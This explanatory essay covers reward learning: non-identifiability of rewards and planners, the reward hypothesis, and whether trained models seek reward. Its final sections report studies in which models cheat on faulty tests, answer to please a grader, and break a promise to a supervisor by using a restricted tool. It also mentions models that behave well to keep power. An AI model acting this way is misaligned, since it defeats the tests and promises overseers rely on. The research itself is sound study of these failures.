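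Most methods assume that people pursue their reward optimally, apart from random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward fit the person's behaviour if the planner turns that reward into the person's policy.

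Suppose a system goes left at a fork 80% of the time. We can describe it with the kind of noisy policy that MacDermott and colleagues fitted to the mouse. The odds of going left rather than right are then exp(β · (r_L − r_R)), where r_L and r_R are the rewards for left and right. If β is negative, the system tends to go toward the lower reward. At least three descriptions fit the system's behavior.

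| Description | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy seeker of left | 1 | 0 | β = 1.39 |
| Noisy avoider of left | −1 | 0 | β = −1.39 |
| Device | 0 | 0 | Goes left with probability 0.8, whatever the reward |

More observations can't distinguish the three descriptions, because all three assign the same probability to any given record. But the differences between them matter to anyone who wants to assist the system. We should clear the left-hand path for the seeker and block it for the avoider, but we have no reason to do either for the device.

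Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. One such planner ignores its reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. They also show that whatever policy an assistant follows without knowing the reward, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible one.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

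We might hope to exclude the strange pairs by preferring short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some of the strangest pairs are among the shortest:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

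Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long, and building any of these pairs from it takes another 100 bits. Suppose also that a 20-bit program can apply a planner to a reward. Every pair that fits her must then be at least 999,980 bits long, since otherwise the pair and the 20-bit program would together make a shorter program for her policy. The true pair can therefore be at most 120 bits shorter than the empty ones.

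An observer who halves the probability for each extra bit would still find 120 bits decisive, so the argument also needs the true pair to be longer than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it has to specify how much of everything she does is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to separate this effect from how much each person likes chocolate. The claim that the true pair is longer is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture and concede that in a contrived programming language the true pair could be a single digit.

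Their argument about opposite rewards needs fewer assumptions. If a planner and a reward fit someone's behaviour, so does the pair with both signs reversed. Similarly, a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same entropy score as one that always finds it. The two planner-reward pairs differ in description length by only a few bits, and which is shorter may depend on details of the programming language unrelated to the person. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the general problem either, because a planner that doesn't use its reward takes about as long to run as the policy.

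### When the planner is known

Suppose we know the planner, for example that the person is a noisy seeker with β = 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between rewards would still be undetectable even with unlimited data.

One of these differences is potential shaping. Suppose a woman walks through a park to the station, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. If she gets 0 for entering the park and 5 for reaching the station, the walk is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If she gets 9 for entering the park and −5 for going on to the station, it is worth 9 − 0.9 × 5, which is also 4.5. In general, we can replace a reward R₁ with

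R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a leads from state s to s′, γ is the discount (0.9 here), and Φ is any function of the state that is 0 where the task ends. In the example, Φ is 10 in the park and 0 elsewhere. The formula also charges her 1 for each step she stays in the park, so she still has a reason to leave. Every plan from the same starting point changes in value by the same amount, and her behaviour stays the same.

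Rewards that assign different values to chance outcomes can also lead to the same behaviour. A robot on the icy floor tries to move right but slips to the left with probability 0.25. One reward gives it 4 for arriving on the right and 0 for slipping, while another gives it 0 for arriving and 12 for slipping. Both average 3, so they lead to the same behaviour. If grit on the floor reduces the probability of slipping to 0.05, the averages become 3.8 and 0.6. A robot that could get 2 by staying where it is would now set off under the first reward and stay put under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions change, data from the old environment may not constrain the expected reward at all. The result requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads.

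When rewards depend only on the state and the action, this problem disappears, but potential shaping remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment and starting distribution, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards of state-action pairs that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is a property of the model, so a better estimator could not remove it.

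The person's mistakes can help us infer her rewards. If she always took the better action, we would learn only which action was better. If she takes it 80% of the time and β is 1, the rewards differ by 1.39, and if she takes it 99% of the time, they differ by 4.60. Calculating these differences requires knowing β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies competitive games in which β is unknown and finds that the data can't separate it from the scale of the rewards, just as doubling the mouse's utilities only halved the best β. The paper therefore fixes the scale by convention.

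Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. All the rewards that fit a noisy seeker give the same best policy in the environment where we watched her. For a new environment, it helps to have watched her in several others where actions have different effects. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that with enough such variety, a learned reward transfers even if it isn't unique. But variety doesn't remove the ambiguity about the planner, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour in every environment.

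An observer who knows an agent's reward, and knows that it plans optimally, may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows one treatment succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models can agree on all the earlier data but differ on these patients. The first model gives the treatments success rates of 80% and 20%, and the second gives them 40% and 80%. The AI would therefore switch treatments only if it had the second model, and its earlier behaviour doesn't indicate which one it has. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out particular actions in a new environment, though not in this one.

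### Whether a notion of choice would help

If we add that the system at the fork freely chose to go left, we still can't rule out the avoider, because people can freely choose things that are bad for them. To rule it out, we need a premise about rationality, for instance that the system earns more reward than it would by moving at random. To rule out the device too, we must also assume that the system has a reward.

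The list of options matters. If the door to the right-hand path is locked on four days out of five, a system that goes right whenever it can will still go left 80% of the time. An observer who didn't know about the lock would wrongly infer that the system prefers left. She needs to know what would have happened if the system had tried to go right. This is an output counterfactual, but she can test it by trying the door herself. Assuming that the system performs an undefined act of picking wouldn't help her find this out.

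Economists who infer preferences from purchases rely on a similar premise about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. They call such premises normative assumptions, because observation can't supply them. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so people must share some of these assumptions. This agreement makes the assumptions usable but doesn't prove them correct.

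Looking inside the system may help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the four tens, based on his manner. Her call is consistent with both rewards, though they are exact opposites. If we could read her decision procedure and found that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning, and identifying that part requires further assumptions.

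Even a correctly inferred reward can be a bad thing to maximise. Suppose a person could achieve a reward of 10, but her mistakes keep her at 6. A machine that maximises her reward could increase it by taking over her decisions, or by altering her until she stops making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework has no concept of self-determination that would count against this.

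### Which goals a reward can express

A designer who knows what she wants needs a reward that ranks policies as she does. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, such a reward always exists, because any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

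The preferences are over probability distributions of finite histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions or, when the goal belongs to a designer, a sequence of the designer's own observations. One policy is better than another only if it eventually leads to a better distribution of histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward, depending only on the latest step, exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

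- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two distributions with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

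The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u. With the fifth, u splits into rewards for single steps:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t is the first step and h is the rest of the history.

Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping average energy use at or below 10 units. Plan A delivers 5 parcels with 10 units and plan B delivers 8 with 12, so the company prefers A. Now suppose it uses A or B on only half of all days, and on the other half uses plan C, which delivers 2 parcels with 4 units. Mixing A with C averages 3.5 parcels with 7 units, and mixing B with C averages 5 parcels with 8 units. Both mixtures meet the energy limit, so the company now prefers the one with B, and this reversal violates independence.

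Thornley's agents, which have no preference between short and long runs, violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values can't be compared or measured on one scale.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no suitable step-by-step reward. For example, a designer may want a robot to turn left in one of two rooms and right in the other, but not mind which is which. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal under such a reward, then both turns are optimal in each room, so turning left in both rooms is optimal too. A step-by-step reward can express the task if the robot's state includes which way it turned before.

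If nobody ever presses the shutdown button, a robot that would stop in response to a press produces the same histories as one that would carry on. A reward that ranks policies only by their histories therefore cannot favour the first robot. A designer who cares about this input counterfactual has to make sure that someone sometimes presses the button.

The designer must rank distributions rather than options, and some of these distributions may be impossible for any policy to produce. But the theorem doesn't define preference. If we define it by what the designer would pick when offered two distributions, it becomes an input counterfactual about her.

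### From a reward to a trained policy

Training may not find the best policy even if the reward ranks all policies correctly. Let F(R) be the policy that training with reward R would produce, and let V be the value of a policy to the designer. She needs

R* ∈ arg max over R of V(F(R)).

To compare candidate rewards, she has to know what each would lead to, including the ones she never uses. The reward is an input to training, so F consists of input counterfactuals about the training process and how the environment responds. These counterfactuals concern training runs, not the trained agent's options. She can find some of them by running the training, though this may be expensive. To calculate V, she also has to know what would happen if the resulting policy were deployed.

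Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that F(R) is the optimal policy for R. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin and 1,000 for pressing a button that controls its reward. The optimal policy is to press the button. But suppose the robot initially has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it on each attempt. If that chance doesn't rise during 10,000 training attempts, there is a 99% chance that the robot never presses the button. If it never does, the reward of 1,000 has no effect, because training responds only to rewards that the robot receives.

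Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the robot gets a reward for putting rubbish away, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot need not come to care about the reward, just as a robot trained in a blue room need not come to care about blue walls. Selecting for high reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. Turner concludes that trained agents probably won't value reward for its own sake, and that designers shouldn't think of reward as a utility function. His argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world.

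In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano replied that a system that understands its situation will do better by taking the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the former. He thought incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes answered that the two might match in the early examples, so the system could come to care about the task then and later avoid situations that would change its goal. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when small mismatches are always present. When people rate the answers, for example, a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often, and how early in training, reward differs from task completion.

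Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), explain why the reward alone doesn't determine a model's motivation. Suppose a coding model gets a point for each test its program passes, and 5 of the 100 tests are wrong. A model that only wants correct programs scores 95. A model that wants reward scores 100. So does one that wants long-term power and behaves well to keep its influence, and one with a set of habits that happen to suit the tests. Training favours these three over the motivation the designer intended, but doesn't distinguish between them. Which one results depends on what the model had learned before, how simple each motivation is to represent and how the developers check their models.

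### Evidence from trained models

These motivations can produce identical behaviour in training, so an experiment has to change something else to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes its grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the leadership should change their behaviour in opposite directions.

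In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't complete its task without the tool. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the released model.

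Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asks for a random odd number, but an o3 checkpoint answers 4 because stray text beside the request indicates that a grader rewards even numbers.

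This is strong evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it thinks the grader rewards, as Christiano expected. It only partly contradicts Turner, who was writing about agents that would give up the task to get the reward, because in the promise test the model could do the task and still get the reward. The odd-number case comes closer to what he meant, though Højmark and colleagues picked it as a striking example. Their measure also doesn't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Turner had noted that he hadn't analysed systems that start as language models. He has since decided that reward-seeking is more likely than he had thought, partly because such models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

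Training on a faulty reward can also change how a model behaves in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat for reward also became more misaligned in other tests, while models that never learned to cheat did not. When prompts during training presented the cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that hadn't. Training on documents with the same message led models to express the belief that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, but it did not prevent the wider misalignment.

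That last result suggests some caution about experiments that use documents to change beliefs. If a model barely responds to documents about its grader, it may not care about the grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs deeply enough to affect what it does. A difference of 78 points is hard to explain by such a failure to change beliefs. The result with the prompts matters for the designer's problem because the prompts changed what the models became without any change in the reward. F therefore has to take the whole training set-up as its input, including the starting model and the instructions it sees, and a designer who compares only rewards may miss the difference that matters most.
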